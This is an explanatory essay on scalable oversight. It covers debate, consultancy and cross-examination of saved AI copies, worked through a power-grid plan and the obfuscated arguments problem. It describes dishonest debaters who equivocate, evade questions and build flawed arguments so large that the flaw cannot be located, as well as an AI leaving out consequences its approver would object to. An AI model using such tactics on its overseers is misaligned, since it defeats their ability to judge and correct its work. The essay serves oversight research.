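# Whether cross-examining an honest AI restores human evaluation of complex outputs

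## What would it mean to evaluate an AI's work by questioning it?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check on their own. The problem comes up when a person, here called the approver, must accept or reject a proof, scientific report, engineering plan or other AI output that is too long to read or too technical to follow. Approvers have limited time and often no training in the subject.

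One proposal is for the approver to question the AI instead of reading all of its work. Doctoral examiners do something similar. They question a candidate on pages they choose instead of redoing every calculation in the thesis, and good answers give them some reason to trust the rest. An approver can cross-examine an AI by asking follow-up questions about a claim it made and comparing its answers with each other and with the claim. The approver can also spot-check an argument by checking a small sample of its steps.

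The proposal looks most promising when the AI is honest, meaning that it asserts only what it believes and answers questions truthfully, including questions about its own confidence. An approver questioning such a system does not have to catch lies, but she still has to catch other problems, as the following example shows.

### A plan with 1,024 supporting claims

Suppose a storm has wrecked a city's power grid and an AI has written a plan for rebuilding it. The city official who must approve the plan understands budgets and contracts but is not an electrical engineer. The plan's top claim is that this design will restore a reliable supply to the whole city within four years. That claim rests on two others: the finished network can carry the city's load, and crews can build it in the proposed order without cutting off power to the hospitals. Each of those rests on two more, and so on, until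 there are 2^10 = 1,024 claims ten levels below the top claim. Each claim at the bottom is small enough for the official to judge directly, such as the claim that a certain transformer has a certain rating. This structure of claims and sub-claims is an argument tree, and the claims at the bottom are its leaves.

Besides judging the 1,024 leaves, somebody has to decide at each of the 1,023 branching points above them whether the two lower claims, if true, establish the upper one. That makes 2,047 judgements, which at fifteen minutes each would take about 512 hours, or nearly thirteen weeks of full-time work. A single path from the top of the tree to one leaf requires only eleven judgements, ten for the branching points and one for the leaf, which the official could make in an afternoon. Some leaves of a real plan could be false without harm, but in the worst case the plan needs all 1,024 to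 be true.

### Four things an honest AI may or may not deliver

An AI is honest if what it asserts matches what it believes, but its beliefs about the grid can still be incorrect. If the AI worked from a flood map that is ten years out of date, it will truthfully report that it expects the site of a new substation to stay dry, even though the site will flood.

Debate researchers mostly set honest mistakes aside. In *Debate update* (2020), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano said they were concerned with harms from misalignment rather than incompetence, meaning harms from a model that knows what a dangerous action will lead to and knows that people would object. In 2021, Barnes told Daniel Filan on his AI research podcast, AXRP, that debate will not help with a robot that walks off a cliff because it does not know what cliffs are. An approver who worries about honest mistakes is therefore using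 procedures designed mainly for another purpose.

An honest AI can also leave things out. Suppose the rebuilding sequence puts the eastern districts on rationed power for two winters. The AI knows this but doesn't mention it because nobody asks, and everything it has said is true. Barnes and Christiano wanted models to "honestly tell us everything they know". Their working definition was that a model that recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences should also tell people what those consequences are. To meet it, the AI must volunteer all of those consequences as well as answer questions truthfully. The official can try to get this with an open question ("What would I object to if I knew about it?"), and an honest AI that understands her concerns will do its best to answer. For a large plan, the full answer may be as long as the plan.

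The approver's own understanding also matters, and no property of the AI guarantees it. Barnes and Christiano point out that human experts have good reason to be 90% confident in far more conclusions than they could support, in reasonable time, with an argument whose every step a layperson can verify. Experts reason with concepts that laypeople lack, and they trust those concepts partly from experience. An AI that has learned from the fault records of thousands of substations may recognise a bad switchgear layout as a veteran engineer does, without reasoning step by step. Barnes told Filan that debate handles this kind of knowledge badly, because checking a rule of thumb that "worked on all the training data" would mean going back through the training data. The AI may therefore be honest, right and entirely forthcoming while the approver still has no idea why the layout is bad.

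### Evaluation and deference

The shortest question the official could ask is "Is this plan good?" An honest AI that believes in the plan will say yes. If the AI is also calibrated, its stated confidence is informative, because about 90% of the claims to which a calibrated system gives 90% probability are true. Approving the plan because the AI answered "yes, 95%" might be sensible, and airline passengers act on similar grounds. But the official would be deferring to the AI, accepting its conclusion because she trusts it, without having evaluated the reasons. She would have learned about the AI but not about the grid. Calibration is also a property of many claims together, so it gives her no way to tell whether this plan is one of the nineteen in twenty that work or the one that fails.

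A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the approver's procedure could have revealed a sincere mistake by the AI. The single question could not, because the AI would answer yes whether it was right or wrong about the plan. If the official had asked what the claim about the substation site was based on, she might have noticed the date on the flood map.

In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, who works on scalable oversight with colleagues at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, hopes that every answer people rely on will trace back to a setting in which a human fully understood why it is correct, while "not deferring much to the model itself". The official will not meet that standard for 2,047 judgements in an afternoon. Realistically, she might examine thirty leaves, find them sound and take the other 994 on trust. Her verdict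 would then be part evaluation and part deference, in proportions that depend on how she chose the thirty and on how errors tend to spread through such plans.

Some questions that look like evaluation rely more on deference than they seem to. The official should ask an honest AI "Which claims are you least sure of?", but she has to take the resulting ranking on trust. If the error is in a claim the AI is confident about, the ranking will make her less likely to check it.

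### Debate and consultancy

Researchers have studied two formal procedures in which a person draws on better-informed systems to reach a verdict. They call this person the judge, which is another name for the approver. One procedure is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 while at OpenAI. *AI safety via debate* describes two AI systems that each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If an answer is too long to show, such as a hundred-page report, the debaters reveal small parts of it during the debate. The paper proposes debate chiefly as a way to train a system, which would afterwards give good answers without a debate each time. In the version that Bowman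 describes, the judge chooses between two given answers, and each debater is told to argue for one of them and support its claims with evidence. The judge may stay at fifty-fifty if neither debater has made a complete case.

Consultancy removes one of the two debaters, so the judge hears or questions a single better-informed adviser. In Bowman's experiments, the adviser had to defend an answer the experimenters had picked and scored only if the judge chose it. An adviser assigned a wrong answer therefore has a motive to mislead, although the judge may become suspicious and rule against it if it is too obviously slippery. With no opponent to raise objections, the judge has to think of all the questions. In a variant called open consultancy, the adviser chooses its own answer. An official who questions an honest AI about the grid is in a similar position, with an adviser that will not argue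 for anything it disbelieves.

A member of Bowman's audience asked him, in effect, why debate needs an opponent at all, since science gets by with peer review, in which authors argue for what they actually think. Bowman replied that people can usually count on a person who argues for a claim to believe it, but that he did not want to assume this of language models. He thought a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect, was the better comparison. This reason for having an opponent no longer applies if the AI is honest, but an opponent could still help because it might know where to look for problems.

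### The original hope: one path through the tree

Debate seemed to offer a way to judge enormous arguments because the judge doesn't have to see most of the argument. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A full case for either place would have to cover beaches, temperatures and every rival destination, but this exchange follows only one line of argument. If both debaters are strong and each has picked the best reply available, how that line ends is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur at the board game Go, who cannot assess two professionals' moves but can see who wins a game between them and conclude that the winner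 is probably the better player.

Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows the mechanism more exactly. Suppose the task is scaled down to the numbers from 1 to 1,024, which include 172 primes, and Alice claims there are 173. She must then say how many are in the lower half and how many are in the upper half. Her two figures must add up to 173, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob, who can count the primes, names a half where her figure is wrong. Alice splits that half in turn, and Bob again names a part where her figure is wrong. After ten splits, one number remains, about which Alice has made a false statement, and the judge checks whether it is prime. With ten additions and one small test, the judge has caught an error in a total that he never worked out. If Alice had said 172 and split it truthfully, Bob would have had no wrong half to name.

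The grid plan has the same structure. An opponent who knows the plan is bad says which of the two top claims is false, then which of the two claims beneath that one is false, and after ten such choices the official reaches a single transformer. Barnes described this to Filan as one debater having a tree in its head and a second walking down it in search of a flawed leaf. If the second debater ends at a sound leaf, the judge can be confident in the whole tree.

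That inference depends heavily on who chooses the path. Barnes said in the same conversation that a transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the opposing debater played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. If the official chose her own path by tossing a coin at each branch, she would reach any given leaf once in 1,024 attempts on average, and she would learn almost nothing about the other leaves from finding one sound. Irving and colleagues based the whole approach on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they were clear that only experiments could settle whether it holds in a given setting.

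Barnes and Christiano recall having expected that debate could verify anything a model knows, provided humans could follow some argument for it step by step. The argument could be any length, because the debaters would unpack only the parts that mattered. They had also strengthened the procedure, for instance by letting a debater question a saved copy of its opponent. By the time of *Debate update*, they considered their expectation too optimistic, because they had met arguments in which neither debater could say which half contained the error, a problem Bob doesn't have with prime numbers because he can always count.

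### Is checking easier than producing?

All of this assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Irving and colleagues place this assumption at the second of several levels of task difficulty. At the first level, a person can demonstrate the task. At the second, a person cannot do the task but can judge the result on sight, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. At higher levels, the person cannot judge the result until somebody points out its flaws, and an alleged flaw may itself need scrutiny before the person can decide whether it is real. They proposed debate for these higher levels.

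Writers disagree about how often checking a solution is easier than producing it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, sees this asymmetry everywhere. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, and a website that took engineers years to write can be tried out quickly. Jan Leike, in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, concedes that people are poor at finding bugs in a large body of code, but argues that they are much better at confirming a bug that a second model has pointed out. According to John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Paul Christiano holds the stronger view that checking solutions is generally "easy". Eliezer Yudkowsky, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), denies that humans can inspect the output of an AI more capable than themselves and tell whether its consequences will be good, because the output acts through a world they only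 partly understand. Wentworth objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the familiar examples come from a class of problems that computer scientists define by how easy their solutions are to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder than producing. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell, for every program, whether it stops. One commenter answered that a client who receives a baffling program can send it back and ask for one whose behavior is obvious, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. The reply was that such checking takes little effort only because nobody expects it to catch everything.

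That last exchange comes closest to the official's difficulty. If somebody tells her that the plan gives the wrong rating for one transformer, she can call the manufacturer and settle it in ten minutes. To approve the plan, she needs to know that all 1,024 claims and every connection between them are free of such errors, and being good at checking one reported error doesn't make her good at that. Honesty helps with part of this, because several of the objections to easy checking assume an adversary who hides the flaw where the checker won't look, which an honest AI wouldn't do. But Yudkowsky's point about consequences and the problem of the outdated flood map don't depend on an adversary, and an honest AI would name the false claim only if it knew which one it was.

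## What does cross-examination catch, and what does it miss?

Cross-examination entered debate research because human debaters kept getting away with vague answers. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, with people standing in for the AI systems. Two people who understood a physics problem argued about it before a judge who did not. One problem was what happens to the water level when an ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the correct answer honestly, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by whatever means worked. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In the early debates, where both sides wrote free text, even smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour could not reliably choose the correct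 answer.

The honest debater could not make the dishonest one commit to an answer. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater understood the question but asked what "density varying" meant, then asked a question of their own. Other dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, and the judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

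The team responded by having each debater support a position with a few short claims, while the opponent objected to particular ones. Each later round dealt with only one disputed objection, until the debate reached a narrow point that the judge used to decide the whole debate. This made it harder to change the subject, but it gave the debaters only 250 characters for an argument about concepts new to the judge. Almost any statement of that length is ambiguous, and the dishonest debaters soon learned to exploit the ambiguity.

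### An iceberg with two meanings

One of the debates concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. (An object's displacement is the volume of water it pushes aside.)

The argument fails on either reading of "the iceberg." If it means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, because more ice is now under water. But that ice only replaced air that was below the waterline, so the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but there is no increase. A debater who hasn't chosen a reading can still defend each step separately, by meaning the ice alone when the opponent disputes the increase and the ice with its air when the opponent disputes that an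 increase would cause a spill.

The honest debater could try to explain the switch to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably, because the judge had to remember two rounds of argument and notice that one phrase had changed meaning between them. The judge also could not rule against anyone who spoke ambiguously, because honest debaters, limited to 250 characters, did so too.

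### Questioning a saved copy

As a remedy, the organisers save a copy of the debater each time it makes a claim, which is possible with software but not with people. The opponent can later put a short question to that copy, such as whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. The copy has a record of the debate only up to its own claim, so it has no information about which step is now in dispute and cannot choose the meaning that best answers the current attack.

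The opponent uses the copy's answer to choose which claim to challenge. If the copy answers "only the ice", the opponent challenges the step from greater displacement to spilling water. If it answers "ice and air", the opponent challenges the claim that displacement increases. If the debater later gives a different meaning, the opponent quotes the copy's answer to the judge, who can see the contradiction without understanding much physics. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends time only on the answers a debater quotes.

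A debater may also refuse to give a definite answer, for instance by replying that the question is wrongly framed. If the debater later relies on the same claim, the opponent can quote the refusal. Barnes and colleagues thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat cross-examination. Their evidence that the method helped in practice came from several examples rather than a measured comparison.

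Copying a language model takes almost no effort. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that one can question the same model again after removing the debate's earlier messages from the text it reads.

Human debaters needed a substitute, so Barnes and colleagues proposed a team version in which each side has two members, one of whom leaves the room. The two who remain argue and write notes about what they mean, which both of them can read but the judge cannot. If debater A suspects that debater B has adjusted an answer to suit how the debate has gone, A can challenge it. B's partner then comes in, reads the debate and the notes only up to the original statement, and answers the same question. A's partner sees the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from B's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for A's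 team. B's best protection is to write clear notes early and stick to them, so that the two answers look alike.

The team had not tried this version when they described it, and a commenter soon pointed out that a side that expects to lose can challenge at random, because a blind guess is right half the time. Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler form in which the absent teammate sees only the debate up to the statement and then answers the cross-examination questions. They also let debaters agree in advance how they would answer. If an answer was still a surprise, the questioner could go back to where the disputed term first appeared and continue from there. This required good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back.

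### What the theory promised

Computer scientists classify problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. An amount of time or memory is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Exponential amounts, which may double with each character added to the question, soon become unmanageable. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer procedure that runs in polynomial time so that they could study debate mathematically.

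Working alone, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If one AI supplies an answer with evidence the judge can check, the judge can also handle harder questions, those in the class NP. Adding a second AI extends the range further. The judge now accepts Alice's answer if she has a statement that holds up against every reply Bob could make. With more rounds, Alice must have a reply of her own to everything Bob could say, that reply must hold up against everything he could say next, and so on. With a polynomial number of rounds and perfect play, debate reaches the class PSPACE, the yes-or-no questions a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Another is what state a simulated physical process will be in after an exponential number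 of steps, provided that each state is small enough to write down.

Debate without cross-examination can solve only problems in PSPACE because the judge must be able to read everything that matters. If the simulated state is too large for the transcript, the dishonest debater can give only a short description of the state halfway through the computation, and many exact states will fit that description. Some of them follow correctly from the start and others lead correctly to the claimed end, but none does both. This is the iceberg argument with an exponential number of meanings instead of two. After a couple of splits, the honest debater cannot find out which half is false with a reasonable number of questions.

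Copies solve this problem in theory. The honest debater can ask a copy saved at the beginning for any single digit of any intermediate state. The copy has no information about which part of the simulation will later be disputed, so consistent answers are equivalent to a written record of the whole simulation, which nobody could actually produce. The honest debater uses these answers to find the false step. If the dishonest debater then changes a digit to avoid being caught, the honest debater asks the copy for that digit several times and shows the judge an answer that contradicts the change.

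Barnes and colleagues showed that debate with cross-examination can settle any question in NEXP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof may be exponentially long. NEXP contains PSPACE, and computer scientists believe it is larger. The result meant that a judge with little time could identify the right answer even when the only full justification was a proof far too long for anyone to read.

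Both results assume debaters with unlimited computation, who can find the false half of any argument, however large. Neither guarantee carries over to debaters with limited computation. Irving and colleagues described their own complexity results as only analogies. The cross-examination result also assumes the honest debater knows how the other debater's copies will answer, which the team justified by making the two debaters copies of each other.

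Mathematicians have known since the early 1990s that a judge limited to polynomial time can check any claim in PSPACE by questioning one untrusted source with unlimited computing power, with no opponent present. This result bears on an approver who has only a single AI to question. But as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, the theorem applies to tasks with exact mathematical definitions, and it fails when some of the steps are human judgements that nobody can write down as a formula. They solved this by bringing back the competing AI.

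### Questioning one honest AI

The city official from the earlier example has a single AI that does not lie. It won't deliberately shift the meaning of its words to evade her questions, but it may have used them loosely, and she may have misread them. If she asks what "reliable" means in the plan, it might answer that the average household will lose power for less than two hours a year, not counting storms as bad as the last one. She had probably assumed that the new grid would survive another such storm. No step in the plan was false, but if she hadn't asked, she would have approved a different plan from the one she had in mind.

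Questions about assumptions and consequences are useful in the same way, and would reveal the flood map and the two winters of rationed power. A dishonest adviser could have hidden both, and a judge would then have needed an opponent or some luck to discover them.

Separate copies are still useful with an honest AI, because a model that can read its own earlier answers may simply repeat them. If copies that cannot see each other's answers disagree, the AI may be confused. Barnes and colleagues describe a dishonest debater who claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debater gets the extra one by claiming three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". An honest AI could make the same mistake without noticing. Asked to list the primes, one copy would give 2, 3 and 5 for the first range, and another would give 5 and 7 for the second. Each list is right on some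 reading of its range, but 5 appears in both, so the questioner can find the error without counting the primes up to 20.

The official can also compare how confident the copies say they are. Suppose one copy gives the whole plan a 95% chance of working, and another gives an 85% chance that crews can build the network in the proposed order. The plan works only if crews can build in that order, so the first figure should be no higher than the second. The official doesn't know which figure to believe, but she knows that at least one is wrong and where to ask next.

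Disagreement between copies does not always mean that something is wrong with the plan. A commenter on the team version noted that two honest people could easily give different answers to an obscure enough question. The rules for debate also let the questioner ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, who could then see one odd answer and none of the nine consistent ones. This may be acceptable when a rival is trying to expose a liar, but an approver who wants to learn how sure an honest AI is should look at all ten.

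### Errors that every copy shares

A dishonest debater under cross-examination can either answer inconsistently, which lets the opponent point out the contradiction, or answer consistently, which lets the opponent attack the false step. Comparing answers catches only the inconsistent debater. To catch a consistent one, debate relies on an opponent who knows which step is false, and the official has no such opponent. If the AI sincerely believes the outdated flood map, ten copies of it will tell her that the substation site will stay dry. Their agreement is little better evidence than a single answer, because they learned from the same data and read the same documents.

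She can still catch the error by asking where the belief came from, this time because she can check the map's date against a source outside the AI, such as the city's water department. But she has to ask about this particular claim among 1,024 and realise that a ten-year-old map might be wrong. When the AI's belief comes from patterns in thousands of fault records, there may be no date or document for her to check.

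An AI can also be consistently wrong about how to divide up the problem. In the physics debates, Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest debaters break a question down in the wrong way, then make claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. An honest AI could do this by mistake. Suppose the grid plan's two main claims are about the network's capacity and the building sequence, and neither covers whether manufacturers can deliver the transformers in time. The official could question the AI about both claims at length and get only true, consistent answers. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each debate round about which answer that round's claims favour when taken together. The official can ask her AI something similar, but if it wrongly thinks the two claims cover deliveries, it will say they are enough.

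### Questions the approver does not think to ask

In the holiday debate between Alaska and Bali, a debater raised the passport objection, which the traveller had not thought of. A traveller who stopped the debate early would have picked Bali, and one who stopped it a turn later would have picked Alaska. Irving and colleagues deliberately end a debate when one side believes that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide. An official questioning a single AI normally stops when she runs out of questions, which is also when she feels ready to decide.

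She can ask the AI, "What would I most want to know that I haven't asked about?" This works very well for the traveller, because the AI knows that the passport will be late and that she cares, and it can tell her in one sentence. She can then keep asking whether anything else would change her mind until the AI says no. That gives her much the same stopping rule as a debate, with an honest adviser in place of an opponent. The method depends on the adviser's honesty, since a dishonest one could defeat it by answering "nothing" straight away.

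The grid plan is harder. The AI can't mention that the flood map is wrong, because it doesn't know. It may also misjudge what matters to her. If most of her questions have been about money, it might list a possible cost overrun first and leave out the two winters of rationing. She can partly correct for this by asking what a hospital director or a resident of the eastern districts would want to know. She can also ask several separate copies the same question. If they name different things, the first list probably left out matters of similar importance. If they all name the same five items, the AI's ranking is stable, but it could still be wrong about what concerns her.

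An honest speaker also has to choose which true things to present. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that a correct verdict does not settle that choice. Their speaker has a second aim, which an honest AI may not have, but any AI that summarises a large plan has to choose what to include. One that believes in the plan might tell the official about the four-year completion date and the new capacity, and mention the rationing only if she asks. If she asks what it left out and why, it will answer truthfully, but it will again choose what to include. She can keep asking about omissions, but at some point she will have to accept the AI's word that the remaining ones would not change her decision.

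## What is the obfuscated arguments problem, and how was it found?

Cross-examination stops a debater from changing the meaning of a claim during a debate. It doesn't help when an argument is too large for either debater to understand, a problem Barnes and colleagues had already encountered in 2019. Under their rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could point to a flaw. A dishonest debater could therefore make a long, slightly flawed argument, and it would stand if the opponent was sure it had a flaw but couldn't locate it.

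In one case, Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the water from both pipes must travel equally far, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she cited Bernoulli's principle, which says that fluid has lower pressure where it flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. On the honest side, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step failed. A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. But the team wanted judges to decide debates on one small claim, because they doubted a judge could weigh two large arguments in an unfamiliar subject.

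The team also worked out what happens in a counting debate when the debaters can't count everything, unlike Bob in the prime number example. Suppose Alice and Bob can count exactly only in short ranges and must estimate in longer ones, but know the right total for one very long range. Alice claims eight more than that total. When she splits the range, she estimates the count in each half and spreads the excess evenly between the two figures. Bob has the same estimates, so both figures look equally plausible to him and he has to pick a half at random. Each choice excludes about half of the remaining error. After ten splits, only around eight of the 1,024 short ranges contain a miscount, and Bob will probably end up at one where Alice's figure is right.

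### Testing debate on physics questions

In August 2020, Barnes posted *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, which asked for people to try to find flaws in the team's debate rules. She planned to start with a few collaborators and, if they found no problem in the rules themselves, to bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. She also offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters for at least two months. In December, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described what the team had learned.

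The debaters again argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics than they did. Judges recruited through Positly, an online service, gave poor verdicts, at least partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly, so the team introduced a screening test. To pass, a judge had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement kept out people who might have solved the debate problems themselves. Because the wording of a problem was sometimes unclear, debaters could also ask another person what it meant. This person knew no more physics than a judge and did not see the debate.

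The debates still narrowed with each round, but debaters now supported an answer by answering sub-questions, and someone had to choose which sub-question to pursue next. If the team let a randomly chosen debater choose, a dishonest one could keep returning to the same point and the debate might never end. The team therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is will regain those points by reaching it, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument will keep losing points without finding a mistake.

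The debaters also needed a way to express uncertainty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the debater whose estimate is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater will win 98% of the time by exaggerating. The team instead used a scoring rule that gives accurate probabilities the highest average score.

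These rules did not help an honest debater who knew that an argument was wrong but not where. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They drew such arguments as trees for problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. None of the early branching points made it clear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without checking every claim. A commenter noticed that in the ball problem, the honest debater's probabilities were those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false and spread the doubt evenly over the parts.

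As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build an argument of this kind for every physics question they had been studying. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best move in a debate may be too hard for the debaters to compute, and Barnes and Christiano did not claim to have discovered that difficulty. The new findings, in their view, were that people debating in ordinary language could often create this situation on purpose and that the result was hard to tell from honest debate.

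### The obfuscated argument and its honest double

They called these arguments obfuscated. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong. A few false steps make the argument invalid, but it is so large that no simple way of going through it is likely to reach one. Neither debater knows where the false steps are, so the honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

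A judge can't safely reject every argument that draws this reply, because a dishonest debater could give the same reply to some honest arguments. In these cases, both debaters know that the conclusion is correct, but the argument is long and conjunctive, which means that nearly all of its steps must be true. A few false steps could therefore invalidate it, and a random search would be unlikely to find them. This lets the dishonest debater claim that the argument contains enough errors to invalidate it, but that they are impossible to locate.

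Barnes and Christiano added one more condition, that the honest debater cannot convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if one existed. The opponent might have missed it, or the honest debater might not know whether the opponent would have found it. The honest debater might also know that the opponent would have found it, but only from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to turn into an argument.

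An honest argument and an obfuscated one look much the same to the judge. In both cases the argument is complicated, and one debater says an error is unlikely enough to trust it, while the other says an error is too likely. Checking a step hardly helps, because every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, and so will almost every step in the obfuscated one.

### RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody knows a practical way to find the primes from the number alone. But a computer can quickly show that the number is not prime without finding its factors.

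Suppose the debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test and offers a two-step proof that the test is reliable. The first step claims that a lemma is true, and the second claims that the lemma implies the test is always right when it finds that a number is not prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X and also argues in two steps, claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore has no prime factors at all. The dishonest debater chooses X so that, as far as anyone can tell, the two claims are about equally likely to be true.

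Taken literally, this version has a small gap. One prime factor of RSA-2048 is smaller than its square root and the other is larger, so an honest debater could always name a false claim by comparing X with the square root. Limiting both claims to numbers up to the square root fixes this, because only the smaller prime is in that range and exactly one claim is then false. An honest debater who could reliably identify the false claim at this split and every later one would find the smaller prime in about a thousand splits, and so factor RSA-2048.

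Neither debater can do that, so the honest one can only answer that, because the primality test is sound, one of the two claims must be wrong. The dishonest debater can likewise answer that one of the proof's two steps must be wrong, but that it is impossible to say which. If the debaters keep splitting, each argument leads to a narrow statement that one of them calls certain and the other calls very probable. This statement is always true in the honest argument and almost always true in the dishonest one, where it is false only if the debaters happen to reach the range that contains the prime. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) extends the example by cutting the numbers into many ranges at once. At most two of the ranges contain a factor, and the opponent can do no better than check every range.

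Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look different. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would then support the proof, while a failure to find a factor would not support the dishonest argument. Judges could also learn to recognize and reject arguments of this type. Barnes told Filan that the proof would not be very long, and one commenter asked why the judge could not verify all of it. Longer arguments are harder to dismiss, and Barnes and Christiano point out that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

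### One false leaf among 1,024

Another of their examples uses only formal logic and shows how one error can hide among any number of true statements. The dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that, as far as either side knows, has a 50% chance of being true, and argues for F in two steps:

- (1) A
- (2) A implies F

In logic, "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. If A is true, only step 2 is false, and if A is false, only step 1 is false. The debaters don't know whether A is true, so they don't know which step is false.

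The dishonest debater then supports each step with two more, using new statements B and C, which also have a 50% chance of being true:

- (1.1) B implies A
- (1.2) (B implies A) implies A
- (2.1) C implies (A implies F)
- (2.2) (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)

The reasoning that connects the steps is valid. If 1.1 and 1.2 are true, A follows, and if 2.1 and 2.2 are true, "A implies F" follows. So the error must be in one of the four leaves.

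Suppose A is true. Leaves 1.1 and 1.2 both end in "implies A", and an implication with a true conclusion is always true, so that half contains no error. In the other half, "A implies F" is false. If C is true, 2.1 is false because it goes from a true statement to a false one, and 2.2 is true because it starts from a false statement. If C is false, the same reasoning makes 2.1 true and 2.2 false.

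Now suppose A is false. Then "A implies F" is true, and 2.1 and 2.2 both end in it, so both are true. The error is in the first half, where only 1.1 is false if B is true, and only 1.2 is false if B is false.

| Case | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | true | true | **false** | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | **false** |
| A false, B true | **false** | true | true | true |
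| A false, B false | true | **false** | true | true |

If A, B and C are independent, each case has a 25% chance, so each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one.

The dishonest debater can split the leaves again in the same way, replacing any claim G with "P implies G" and "(P implies G) implies G", where P is a new statement. If G is true, both new claims are true, whatever P is. If G is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on P. Each new level doubles the number of leaves but still leaves only one false. Ten levels give 2^10 = 1,024 leaves, of which 1,023 are true. The debater supports A with "B implies A" rather than with B itself because a false B would add another false leaf, even when A was true, and make the error easier to find.

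To name the false leaf, an opponent would have to know whether ten different statements are true, one for each branching point on the way down, and each is as likely to be true as false. Knowing that F is false doesn't help, because F is false wherever the error is. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could settle each branching point by counting, but here he could correctly say only that each leaf has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false.

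The example shows that an argument can have valid reasoning throughout, a false conclusion and as small an error rate as its maker likes. Nobody would really argue this way, though. The longest of the 1,024 leaves would be a string of 1,535 letters, not counting the word "implies", and the example doesn't specify how a judge would decide whether a leaf is true.

### What honest arguments look like

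Barnes and Christiano considered two signs that might help a judge recognise an obfuscated argument. One is that the argument doesn't match the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, but honest arguments often don't match it either. For example, a physicist who reaches an answer through intuition or a shortcut has to convince a judge by justifying the shortcut or giving a full argument without it. Neither will look much like her original reasoning.

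The other sign is that obfuscated arguments are long and depend on nearly every step. To see whether honest arguments are any different, Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for some. Each tree had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The debaters' largest disagreement about a leaf was small, with one giving it a probability of about 100% and the other 96%. A judge who was 97% sure would be closer to the debater who said 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have to be at least 99% confident about a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

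Small doubts like these add up. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and each has a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all 30 are true is only about 29%. The dishonest debater can therefore accept every step as very likely and still deny the conclusion.

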